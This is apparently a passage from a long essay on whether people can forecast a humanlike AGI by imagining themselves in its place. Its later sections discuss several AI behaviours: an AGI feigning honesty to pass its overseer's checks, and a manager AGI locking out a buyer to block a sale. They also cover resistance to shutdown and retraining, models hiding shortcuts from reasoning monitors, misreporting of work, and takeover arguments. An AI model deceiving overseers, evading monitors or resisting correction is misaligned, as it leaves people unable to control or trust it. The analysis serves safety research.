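Upbringing matters for prediction because the same drive can attach to different things. Byrnes imagines a man who becomes proud of his knowledge of wine, either because people he admires care about wine or because he loves drinking it. An AGI with a perfect copy of Approval Reward would still want the approval of whomever it had come to admire. Byrnes notes that developers, unlike parents of teenagers, could choose those people. If the AGI grew up solving problems for three engineers who disliked long answers, it might be as proud of being brief as a person is of being honest.

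A reader of Byrnes's essay reported replacing the person whose approval they imagined with a fictional character type of their own choosing. Afterward, they said, they began to feel proud of selfish acts, which they had almost never done before, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's self-report, but it suggests that knowing an agent has Approval Reward doesn't help much in predicting its choices unless one also knows whose approval it seeks.

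Different drives and a different upbringing cause different kinds of error. If the AGI has different drives, it may choose differently from Maya even when she has imagined its situation correctly. A different upbringing mainly leads her to imagine the wrong beliefs and wants, some of which she can correct by asking the AGI. Couples in Eyal and colleagues' last experiment predicted each other much better after asking questions, and an honest AGI could tell Maya whom it admires. Asking would help less with different drives, because the AGI could not so easily tell her which of her own reactions to leave out when she simulates it.

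### Experiences nobody has had

Some inputs may be impossible to imagine. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that people cannot know what it is like to perceive the world by sonar. Someone can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in her mouth, but she learns only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat. Nagel thought the same problem arises between people, for example between him and someone deaf and blind from birth.

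A biologist who understands echolocation can predict that a bat will turn towards a moth without knowing what the bat's life is like. The philosopher Kathleen Akins replied to Nagel in 1993 that studying a bat's nervous system could reveal more about its point of view than he allowed. Both points support theory-based prediction, but they don't help someone who wants to simulate the bat. Simulation can still work when a choice depends on reasoning rather than on what something feels like. An engineer could follow an AGI's reasoning about a lease without knowing what it is like to be the AGI. She would be worse at predicting how long it would hold out in the negotiations, because she would imagine getting tired and the AGI might not.

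In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. People who try to decide whether to have a child by imagining parenthood can't know how it will feel to them or what they will want afterwards.

An AGI might have many experiences that no person has had, such as being paused for a month or meeting a copy of itself. A person who imagines being paused may think of sleep or death, but the AGI might experience it as neither. The AGI itself might not know how it would react the first time. The experience could also change what it wants, so a correct prediction of its wants beforehand could be wrong afterwards.

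Elizabeth Harman has replied to Paul that people can learn what they need to know from those who have already had the experience. Gilbert's speed-dating experiment, in which women predicted their enjoyment best from another woman's report, gives this reply some support. Paul answers that other people's reports may not apply to oneself, and that someone who relies on them gives up choosing from her own point of view. Giving up that point of view matters to a person planning her life, but not to an engineer making a forecast. Whether the reports apply matters less if the engineer can pause a copy of the AGI and see what it does, though she would then be observing the AGI instead of simulating it.

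### Is a nearly human mind more misleading than an alien one?

As an AGI's design approaches the human brain, people's predictions of its behavior might get worse before they get better, like safety on Eth's J-shaped curve. People might be cautious when predicting an obviously alien mind, but keep projecting their own thinking onto one that was nearly human.

Whether this makes the nearly human mind more misleading depends on how readily people stop projecting. Suppose that Maya's forecasts are wrong by 40 percentage points on average when she projects onto a nearly human AGI, by 80 when she projects onto an alien one, and by 30 when she uses any other method. If she projects onto the nearly human AGI 90% of the time, her average error is

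0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 39

She will do better than this with the alien AGI only if she projects onto it less than 18% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show that people would have to be quite good at not projecting.

The experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Ames give some evidence that people project more when an agent seems human or similar to them. But biologists' habit of treating natural selection like a person suggests that people project too much even when there is no mind at all. None of these studies compared forecasts of a nearly human mind with forecasts of an alien one, so the claim that people make larger errors on average about the nearly human mind remains untested.

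A nearly human mind could be more dangerous even if people's predictions about it were more accurate on average, because they might take much longer to notice their mistake. The AGI with only Sympathy Reward behaves as Maya expects whenever kindness and honesty favour the same action. Suppose each decision has an independent 1-in-200 chance of bringing the two into conflict. The chance that she sees no conflict in the first hundred decisions is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. By then she would have a long record of correct predictions and good reason to trust her method. She could find the problem sooner by staging a situation in which a lie would be kind, but only if it occurred to her that such a kind AGI might feel no shame.

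## What if the AGI is far more able and powerful than the person predicting it?

Suppose that programmers give human drives, including shame, to the AGI that runs the small company, and that its upbringing leaves it wanting what a decent manager would want. It also needs only a minute to read every contract the company has ever signed, and it thinks of things that would not occur to Maya in a year. She could know exactly what it wants and still be unable to predict what it will do next by simulating it, because her simulation can't produce solutions that she couldn't find herself.

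### Predicting the result but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a mind far beyond the human range. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Yudkowsky calls the uncertainty of someone predicting such a mind Vingean uncertainty. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, the more capable a program is, the less confident the predictor should be about its exact actions and the more confident about the final outcome.

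The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If Maya could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play those moves herself and be at least as good as Deep Blue. She isn't that good, so she can't predict them all. Its programmers couldn't either, although they knew it would try to win.

Chess ratings show how well people can predict the result. The widely used Elo system gives each player a number and turns the difference between two players, d, into odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 in favour of the stronger one. For a 400-point advantage the odds are 10 to 1, so the stronger player's expected score is

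10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Someone who knows only the two ratings can make this forecast without being able to suggest a single good move.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked the Elo formula against about 2.1 million tournament games and found it largely accurate, though lower-rated human players do a little better than it predicts. For a player rated 2,400 with the white pieces against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872, the formula gives an expected score of about 0.06. Berg's correction raises that to 0.15, partly because moving first helps. But in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs, the stronger program did even better than the formula predicted.

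Maya's confidence about the result comes from a general belief about how Deep Blue works, that it chooses moves that win, and not from her forecasts of those moves. Suppose she gives a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make next, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. Her forecasts of the next move are the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably has a strength she missed if Deep Blue makes it. Her forecast of the result is therefore theory-based prediction, and she would not improve it by imagining herself as Deep Blue.

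The argument doesn't apply to a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where Maya already knows the best moves and no opponent can surprise her by playing well. One reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. That is true in principle, but it would take far too long, and the person would be using the program's way of finding moves instead of their own.

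The argument also shows only that Maya can't predict every move, and she may still predict many of them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes programs called Maia, each trained to predict the moves of human players at a particular rating. The best predictions were right a little over 52% of the time. The worst were right 46% of the time, when the program trained on 1,900-rated players predicted the moves of 1,100-rated players. So the program trained on 1,100-rated players must have predicted at least 46% of the moves of 1,900-rated players, who would be expected to score 0.99 points per game against players rated 1,100. Strong and weak players often make the same move, and the stronger player wins because of the moves on which they differ.

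### An unexpected algorithm

3SUM is the computer science problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the list's length, n². Nobody had lowered that exponent in decades, and many researchers adopted the working hypothesis that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the steps even if the two methods were otherwise equally fast, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the hypothesis.

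Claude found the algorithm after an Anthropic employee asked an internal version to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens, or fragments of text, with no human input along the way. The employee knew what the task was for, but could have predicted this result only by suspecting that the problem was easier than experts believed, and could have predicted the method only by discovering it.

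Claude is a language model and not a humanlike AGI, but the argument from chess depends on ability rather than drives. A good option is much easier to understand than to foresee. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. Once they had seen the approach that worked, they could simplify and extend it. The next month, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM.

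### Aims and options

A person can still predict what a much more able agent wants, but not which options it will think of. These are easy to confuse because among people of similar ability, someone who can predict the first can usually predict the second. For example, if Maya knows that Tom wants to keep his staff and stay on good terms with the bank, she can list most of what he might do.

The company is short of cash again, and the AGI cares about the staff and about keeping its word to the bank. The table gives invented scores for how much each option appeals to the AGI.

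| Option | Staff | Bank | Total | Who thinks of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the staff now and the bank late | +5 | −3 | +2 | Maya and the AGI |
| Pay the bank now and the staff late | −5 | +4 | −1 | Maya and the AGI |
| Pay the bank, and write to each employee in the way most likely to make them happy to wait | +3 | +4 | +7 | Only the AGI |

Maya has the same drives as the AGI and scores the first two options as it does, so she predicts that it will pay the staff first. Instead, it pays the bank first and sends each employee a tailored message. It has read years of their emails and knows that one will respond to an appeal to loyalty and another to the promise of a better job title. Every message is true, and the staff are cheerful. Maya was right about the AGI's drives, and her prediction failed only because the AGI had a third option.

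If somebody had described the third option to Maya, she could have simulated the AGI's reaction to it. She might have felt uneasy about steering thirty people so precisely, and a humanlike AGI might too, in which case the +7 is too high. But people have never been able to steer a whole workforce at once with such precision, so she has no settled feelings about it, and the AGI's feelings may settle differently from hers.

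Byrnes discusses a slower version of this problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. In his example, an AGI wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow society's norms, which forbid drugging people against their will. It could satisfy both wants by gradually changing the norms. Byrnes argues that norms drift without anyone planning it, so the AGI might change them without ever deciding to. But he also argues that an AGI that cared about norms and was good at planning would notice the pattern and object to it. He concludes that the problem isn't hopeless in principle but could easily happen in practice if the two drives were badly balanced.

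*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives need to produce safe behaviour whenever it has an opportunity to go rogue, but don't need to resemble a person's. This is a reasonable standard for a safe system, but a forecaster can't apply it by imagination alone, because she would have to know what those opportunities were.

### Doing what a person would do

Developers could try to avoid surprising options by building a system that does only what its user would do, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a copycat. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he takes the idea seriously because a copycat would not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. But he rejects it because people and machines have different abilities.

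He imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over exactly as she does. Suppose it knocks them over with probability q and stacks them slowly the rest of the time. She never stacks slowly, so the chance that the two do the same thing on a given try is

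0.05 × q

This is highest when q is 1. The robot that copies the person most faithfully always fails, even though she nearly always succeeds. She wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which she never does herself.

The robot is less able than the person, but the same ambiguity arises when the machine is more able. Suppose Maya asks what a conscientious person would do before signing a lease. A person would read the lease and perhaps two or three similar ones. The AGI could read every commercial lease in the country and work out which landlords are desperate. If Maya imagines a person with ordinary abilities, she gets a clear answer, but it describes someone who lacks the AGI's abilities. She could instead imagine a person who has those abilities, but she has no experience of what such a person does.

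Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximise something, such as a judge's rating of how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. The system might then stack the blocks, but there would no longer be a guarantee that it will never do anything its user wouldn't.

### Honesty without any risk of getting caught

So far, the AGI has had more options but the same aims. Power might also change how much weight it gives each aim. In the last section, shame kept a person from lying even when she was certain to get away with it, but that example assumed she would feel just as ashamed however unlikely she was to get caught. If shame shrinks to nothing once detection becomes unthinkable, an agent powerful enough to make detection unthinkable will lie whenever it gains by lying.

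Byrnes went back and forth on this question for a long time. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) presents his thoughts as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies whose detection was inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, the desire for approval keeps the peace among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. An AGI with the same desire and far more power might alter people's brains so that they adored it.

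The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody can gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it, so this kind of pride can't be a strategy for getting approval. The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real people to sustain it, and that people with unchecked power become unhinged. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if people do need that contact, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

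The optimist then argues that Byrnes's honesty rests on a fear of failing by his own standard. Byrnes dreads getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he knows they will think less of him for it. Byrnes ends up closer to the optimist's view. He thinks some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only arise under particular conditions. He puts most hope in pride that grows out of something the AGI already likes. For example, an AGI that hated being confused might come to take pride in being clear and honest with others.

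This is one person's introspection and one carefully chosen statesman. Experiments on power give some further evidence.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some people real control over other people's money. In their first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how many ways the leader could divide the money. In an example from Government Executive (2014), leaders could take $100 and give a follower $70, take $90 and give $90, or take $150 and give $10. Leaders with more followers took more for themselves, and so did leaders with more options.

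Weeks before the second experiment, which had 240 participants, the researchers asked people which division was fair. The vast majority accepted $100 and $70, so a leader who took $150 was breaking a widely endorsed rule. The effect of power also depended on the leaders' testosterone levels.

Part of this result can be explained without assuming that power corrupted the leaders' character. Leaders can't choose the $150 division unless it's offered to them, so people with unchanged motives may behave worse because they have more options, like the AGI with its letters. But the number of followers also mattered, which is harder to explain this way. The researchers didn't set out to vary the chance of getting caught, so the experiments don't directly test the pessimist's claim.

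Other studies suggest that power has a smaller or less consistent effect than the proverb implies. *Cheating at the Top* reports studies in which a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. Dominant people may be more likely both to seek power and to cheat, which would make power look more corrupting than it is. *When those who know do share* repeated a test of whether power makes people keep useful information to themselves. The table shows the average number of important private facts people shared when the researchers gave them no goal beyond the task itself.

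| Experiment | Participants | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 127 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| Second | 123 | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| Third | 185 | 1.71 | 1.37 |

The difference shrank each time. The researchers tested for the pattern they expected from corruption, and the result was statistically significant in the first experiment but not in the second. They concluded that power doesn't undermine sharing. Some research on power is even weaker, because it only prompts people to feel powerful. Two well-known experiments of this kind reported large improvements at golf and darts, but *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* found little or no effect.

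Together these experiments give the pessimist modest support. Real control over others made some people greedier, by an amount that varied with the person and the set-up. But no participant had anything like the power of an AGI that could deceive everyone on Earth, and no experiment can give people that power. Whatever such power would do to people, Maya has never been in a situation where detection was impossible, so when she imagines being the AGI and feels reluctant to lie, she can't tell how much of that reluctance comes from her own small fear of getting caught.

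### When the AGI predicts its predictor

A much more able AGI can also simulate Maya. It could work out how she would interpret each action it might take, then choose the one that leads her to the forecast it wants. People do this at job interviews, so having human drives wouldn't stop an AGI from doing it.

An AGI could learn to deceive people without starting out wanting to. Byrnes suspects that an AGI that learns from people's approval would learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people react immediately to how it seems. He also warns that fear of getting caught wouldn't make an indifferent AGI safer, because it would wait until it had a plan good enough to succeed.

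Suppose Maya thinks it equally likely that the AGI is honest or that it only wants to look honest. An honest AGI passes each of her checks 99% of the time. A pretender that doesn't know what she looks for passes 70% of the time. If the AGI passes ten checks in a row, the probability that it is honest rises to

0.99¹⁰ / (0.99¹⁰ + 0.7¹⁰) ≈ 97%

But the better an AGI understands the person predicting it, the less she can learn from watching it. If a pretender can simulate her, it knows what would make her suspicious and passes her tests 99% of the time, as often as a sincere AGI does. Ten passes then leave the probability that it is sincere at 50%, where it started.

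Intelligence alone doesn't give an agent an understanding of people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* found that Stockfish and Leela, two chess engines far stronger than any human, matched at most 46% of human players' moves. Maia, a third engine, did better because it had learned from human games, and adding the kind of search that makes engines strong made its predictions worse. An AGI that had worked only on proteins might misjudge Maya badly, but one that had managed her colleagues for years would have had plenty of practice at predicting people.

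### More time, more people or more machines

With another week, Maya could read the loan agreement, ask the staff what the AGI has been writing to them, and correct many of her inputs. She would also think of more options. But Claude used 16 million tokens on the way to the 3SUM algorithm, or roughly 12 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 800 hours just to read them, and the AGI would be making new decisions all that time. Extra time also does little to close the imagination gap, because a month of imagining unlimited power is no closer to having it than an hour is.

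A panel of experts would bring more knowledge of leases, banks and people, which would also reduce input errors. How many of the missing options it would find depends on whether its members miss the same ones. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of thinking of any given option. If their chances are independent, ten experts have a

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

chance that at least one of them thinks of it. Now suppose instead that 60% of the AGI's options would never occur to any human, and that each expert has a 50% chance of thinking of each of the rest. Each expert still thinks of 20% of the options on average, but the whole panel finds only about 40%, and adding a thousand more experts would hardly help. The history of 3SUM suggests that people in a field can share a blind spot for decades. They can share an imagination gap too. Milgram's 40 psychiatrists were in effect a panel, and they still expected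 almost everyone to disobey.

Another AI could do more about the missing options, because it could search for them as fast as the AGI does. It could give Maya a list, including the letters to the staff, and she could then use simulation for what it does well, judging how someone with human drives would feel about each option. A helper might also learn how choices change with ability. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single chess program that takes both players' ratings into account. The program predicted moves better than the earlier programs for almost every combination of skill levels. But it learned from people at many levels, and nobody will have records of agents at the AGI's level until such agents exist.

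Maya would also need a reason to trust the list. A proof checker called Lean confirmed each step of the main 3SUM results, so nobody had to trust Claude. No such program can confirm that a list of a manager's options is complete. Byrnes warns that an AGI that wants people to be pleased with its answers will try to be convincing. He points out that AI safety experts already disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must have been convinced by bad ones. A helper much weaker than the AGI would miss some of its options. If an equally able helper left an option off the list, Maya would have to work out whether it had overlooked the option or hidden it, and she would be no better at predicting the helper than the AGI.

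## How much safer is an AGI whose choices people can foresee?

Suppose the founder of the small company decides to sell it to a rival who will dismiss all thirty staff. The AGI that manages the company has human drives, and after six years of working with these people it is as attached to them as a good manager would be. It also controls the bank accounts and every password. Maya can easily predict that it will try to stop the sale, perhaps by locking out the buyer's accountants.

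Her forecast is right, but it helps only if she makes it early enough and someone can act on it. A year earlier, the founder could have kept a second set of passwords. On the morning of the sale, only the AGI can sign in, so Maya can't act on what she foresees. The loyalty that makes the AGI's choice easy to foresee also causes the trouble. Similarly, a humanlike AGI would probably resist shutdown and retraining, because people generally resist death and brainwashing, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025).

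Let h be the chance that an AI attempts something harmful in a given year, f the chance that people foresee the attempt in time, and s the chance that they can stop an attempt they have foreseen. If they stop only what they foresee, the chance of harm is

h × (1 − f × s)

The table uses invented numbers to compare a humanlike AGI with an AI that is harder to predict but less inclined to do harm.

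| | Humanlike AGI | Less predictable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful attempt (h) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that people foresee it in time (f) | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of harm if people can stop half of what they foresee | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| Chance of harm if people can stop 90% of what they foresee | 1.9% | 3.3% |

With these numbers, the humanlike AGI is safer only if people can stop more than about 73% of the attempts they foresee. Foresight is therefore most useful while people still have some control over the machine, especially before they build it or give it the passwords.

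### A thousand forecasts

Suppose that AGIs are in wide use, and that their developers have to make 1,000 critical forecasts a year, any of which could be disastrous if it were wrong. If each forecast is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If an AGI's developers make 1,000 independent forecasts of its choices in a year, and each is right with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them are right is about 5 in 10²³. Yet a forecaster who was right 95% of the time would be far more accurate than the strangers, friends and couples who guessed one another's thoughts and opinions in the experiments described earlier. To have a 90% chance of a year without a mistake, the developers could make no more than about one error in 9,500 forecasts on average.

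High average accuracy can also hide poor predictions of the critical choices. Suppose Maya predicts 100,000 of an AGI's choices with 99.9% accuracy, which means she makes 100 mistakes. If 1,000 of those choices are critical, and she makes all her mistakes on them because the routine ones are easy to predict, she gets only 90% of the critical choices right.

A second safeguard can make up for mediocre forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is right 95% of the time and, pessimistically, that every choice she gets wrong is harmful. Suppose also that the bank holds large payments for a day, and that this catches 99% of the harmful choices she missed. The chance of harm from each critical choice is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 without harm is about 61%. With a forecaster who is right 99.9% of the time and no second safeguard, that chance is only 37%.

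### When copies surprise people together

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, which is unlikely if the AGIs are copies of one system. Suppose that 1,000 companies each employ a copy and that all the copies face the same decision. If Maya has misunderstood one of them, she has probably misunderstood them all.

In the extreme case, her forecasts are either all right or all wrong. With an accuracy of 0.999, the chance that all 1,000 forecasts are right is then 99.9%, up from 37% with independent errors. But on average, one forecast in a thousand is still wrong. If the errors are independent, about one copy surprises her each time she makes 1,000 forecasts. If they are shared, usually no copy surprises her, but once in a thousand times they all do.

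Whether that is worse depends on how the damage adds up. A thousand managers refusing to pay the bank on the same morning could make the bank fail, whereas one manager refusing causes a dispute.

Differences between people give human institutions some protection. Most of Milgram's participants obeyed to the end, but some refused. Forty copies of one participant, in exactly the same situation, would probably have all obeyed or all stopped. Many companies require a second signature on large payments because the second person may object to something the first accepted. A second signature from a copy of the first signer would add much less protection.

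Shared errors have one advantage. If the copies face a decision one at a time, developers can treat the first surprise as a warning about all the other copies, and a correction that works on one should work on the rest. Developers could therefore let a single copy face each new kind of situation first, under close watch.

### Do safe motives have to be humanlike?

The case for building a humanlike AGI would be much stronger if any AI with stranger motives were bound to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue something close to this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith sets out their argument roughly as follows:

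1. Present training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want contains almost nothing that people value.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it wants.
4. If people build superintelligence with these methods, it will therefore take over and create a world that is worthless to them.

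AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes an AI that developers train by rewarding it when people express approval. Once it has more power than it had in training, it may find that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. Or it may have developed an odd preference that it can best satisfy with something as different from human flourishing as sucralose, an artificial sweetener, is from sugar.

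On the book's website, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that even if today's AIs are strange only in extreme cases, the strangeness is evidence that they are not pursuing what their developers intended. It adds that almost every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because it would have options that nobody has had before. Most of the food in a modern shop would likewise have been extreme to our distant ancestors.

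Carlsmith thinks alien motives are plausible, and he accepts that a superintelligence with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. But he argues that developers need only an AI that follows instructions and refuses to do things like seize power or resist shutdown, not one they could trust with the whole future. Such a refusal is a judgement about an action, not an attempt to bring about some state of the world. A person who refuses to lie in this way won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later.

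Carlsmith imagines two AIs to show why an AI's refusal could hold even if its values are somewhat strange. One cares about honesty, and the other cares about "schmonesty", which agreed with honesty throughout its training but differs from it in certain cases. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it encounters. Two honest people may also disagree about a far-fetched case, and we don't conclude that one of them can't be trusted in an unusual situation.

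Carlsmith compares this to programs that recognise cats. Specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool these programs, so the programs must work differently from human vision, but they still recognise most new pictures of cats. Producing the most catlike picture possible would probably require a concept of a cat much closer to the human one. He thinks refusing harmful actions is more like recognising cats, whereas optimising the future is more like producing the most catlike picture.

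However, an AI that refuses to do certain things, such as lie, might still find a way to take power without doing them. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem but points out that an AI with human morals would have it too. According to the traditional argument for AI risk, even an AI that perfectly shared humanity's ideals would take over, because power would help it achieve them. So if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what superintelligence could do, making it humanlike would not be enough to keep people in control.

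One reader of Carlsmith's essay doubted that training could instil such refusals deeply. The reader argued that people follow rules partly because they like to see themselves as people who do, while an AI trained mainly to get results would learn a shallow restriction and work around it. This argument resembles Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, and it is a better argument for giving an AGI human drives than the claim that all alien motives are dangerous.

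The two sides also disagree about what present AIs show. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book's chapter offers "effectively zero empirical research" to show that current training produces alien motives. Carlsmith argues that people who treat an AI's strange behaviour as evidence of danger should treat its good behaviour in new situations as evidence of safety. The same reader replied that an AI that wanted only reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control. That is true, but an AI that really followed instructions would behave well too, so good behaviour under control doesn't show which kind of AI it is.

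If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people can't simulate the AIs that today's methods will produce, whereas a humanlike AGI would at least have wants people could understand. But the danger they describe comes from options nobody has imagined, and simulation wouldn't reveal those even if the AGI's drives were human. If Carlsmith is right, a forecaster only needs to predict whether the AI will refuse the harmful options it actually gets. She could learn a lot about that from tests, without imagining being the AI. Carlsmith concedes that alien motives are harder to predict, so simulation would still help somewhat, but he calls human likeness "only one possible source of confidence."

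His reply is most convincing for moderately capable AIs, whose options developers can still restrict and whose work they can still check. He acknowledges that once AIs with alien drives were smarter than people, relying on them to refuse power would be extremely dangerous.

By "humanlike" motives he means motives built from human concepts, whether or not any person has them. An AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. Maya would understand its goal, but she couldn't predict the AI's choices by consulting her own wants.

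### Other ways to forecast

Developers have other sources of forecasts besides simulation, and most of them don't require the AI to be humanlike.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness | Would it work on a brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A similar mind and the right inputs | Misses options, feelings and drives that the predictor lacks | Only if its drives were humanlike too |
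| Repeated tests | A working copy and realistic situations | Reveals little about situations unlike the tests | Yes |
| Written reasoning | A system that works through problems in words | The words may leave out what drives the choice | Perhaps, if it thought in words |
| Inspecting internal workings | Access to the system and a way to interpret it | Much of what developers can record, they can't yet interpret | Yes in principle, with suitable tools |
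| Trained predictors | A large record of past choices | Unreliable where the record has no similar case | Yes, once there was a record |

Simulation is the only one of the five methods that people could use before the AGI existed, because it requires only the predictor's own mind. It takes almost no resources and can help people choose which situations to test.

Tests can measure a failure rate, but confirming a low rate takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an AGI fails less than once in 1,000 situations of a given kind, developers need a copy of it to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. For the rate of one in 9,500 calculated above, they need about 28,500. Even then, the result applies only to situations like those tested, and it doesn't hold if the AGI behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

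Staging unfamiliar situations can reveal a motive that ordinary ones hide. Carlsmith applies this to evolution, which selected people for having many descendants but gave them a desire for sex. Offering early humans contraceptives would have shown that they didn't care about having descendants. He suggests keeping some tests out of training so they remain a fair check on what the AI has learned.

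A model's behaviour in one setting can sometimes help predict its behaviour in another. *Why do models task game* found that language models that cheat more often on long tasks also tend to invent plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as questions about software that doesn't exist. The link may reflect a general tendency in the models, or only what their developers prioritised.

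The reward function would be the easiest part of a brain-like AGI to inspect, because programmers would have written it. What the AGI had learned would be much harder to interpret, but developers could record every signal in the machine and rerun a decision with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person. A predictor trained on the AGI's past choices would become partly outdated as the AGI kept learning.

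Using several methods helps most if they miss different things. If simulation misses 30% of harmful choices, testing misses 20%, and their errors are independent, the two together miss 6%. But Maya would probably choose the tests by imagining what could go wrong. If it never occurred to her that a kind AGI might feel no shame, she would neither predict the lie nor stage a situation that exposed it. In the worst case, simulation misses everything that testing misses, and the two together miss 20%, the same as testing alone.

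### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models reason in words before they answer. A forecaster can read this reasoning instead of simulating the model, which seems better, but training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

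Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's safety report. Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model's reasoning mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was not part of any released model, and developers can avoid this mistake by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

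Other gaps don't depend on a mistake in training. *Why do models task game* describes models that misreported their work although their reasoning contained no plan to deceive, typically only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether these models intended to deceive or had some habit that produced false reports. Future models may also do less of their thinking in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

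Written reasoning might be even less useful with a brain-like AGI. People do much of their thinking silently, and they choose what to say when they explain themselves. An AGI that worked this way would write an explanation because it expected some benefit from it. Maya could learn from the explanation, as she learns from Tom when he explains why he turned down a job, but she would be reading the AGI's account of its thinking rather than the thinking itself.

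### False trust or useful alarm?

How people react to a humanlike AGI also affects what they do with a forecast of its choices. They may give the AGI powers they can't take back if they trust it too readily, or keep those powers for themselves if it frightens them in time.

In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), Seth Herd argues that seeing AI as humanlike could alarm people in a useful way. Humans have many of the traits that worry AI safety researchers, such as pursuing goals, deceiving one another, and sometimes being dangerous in proportion to their abilities. So someone who pictures an AGI as a kind of person may understand the danger better than someone who pictures a tool. Herd expects AI assistants to seem more human as they gain lasting memories, and to alarm people by pursuing their goals in strange ways. He hopes this will happen while the assistants are still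 too weak to do great damage. He holds this view only weakly, partly because building such assistants could also speed up progress towards dangerous ones.

Herd still accepts much of the reasoning in the 2017 paper he wrote with Jilk, but not its optimistic conclusions, which he says he only half endorsed at the time as a compromise. He gives two reasons:

- An AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are difficult to reverse-engineer.
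- Even with those instincts, people behave well partly because of the society around them, and an AGI would not be in the same position.

His second reason weakens the case for a humanlike AGI even if engineers copy human drives perfectly. Herd points out that ordinary people have taken part in atrocities because they came to believe convenient falsehoods or feared for their families if they refused. When Maya predicts what Tom will do, she assumes he has friends, neighbours and a job to lose. An AGI with Tom's drives and none of these ties might behave quite differently.

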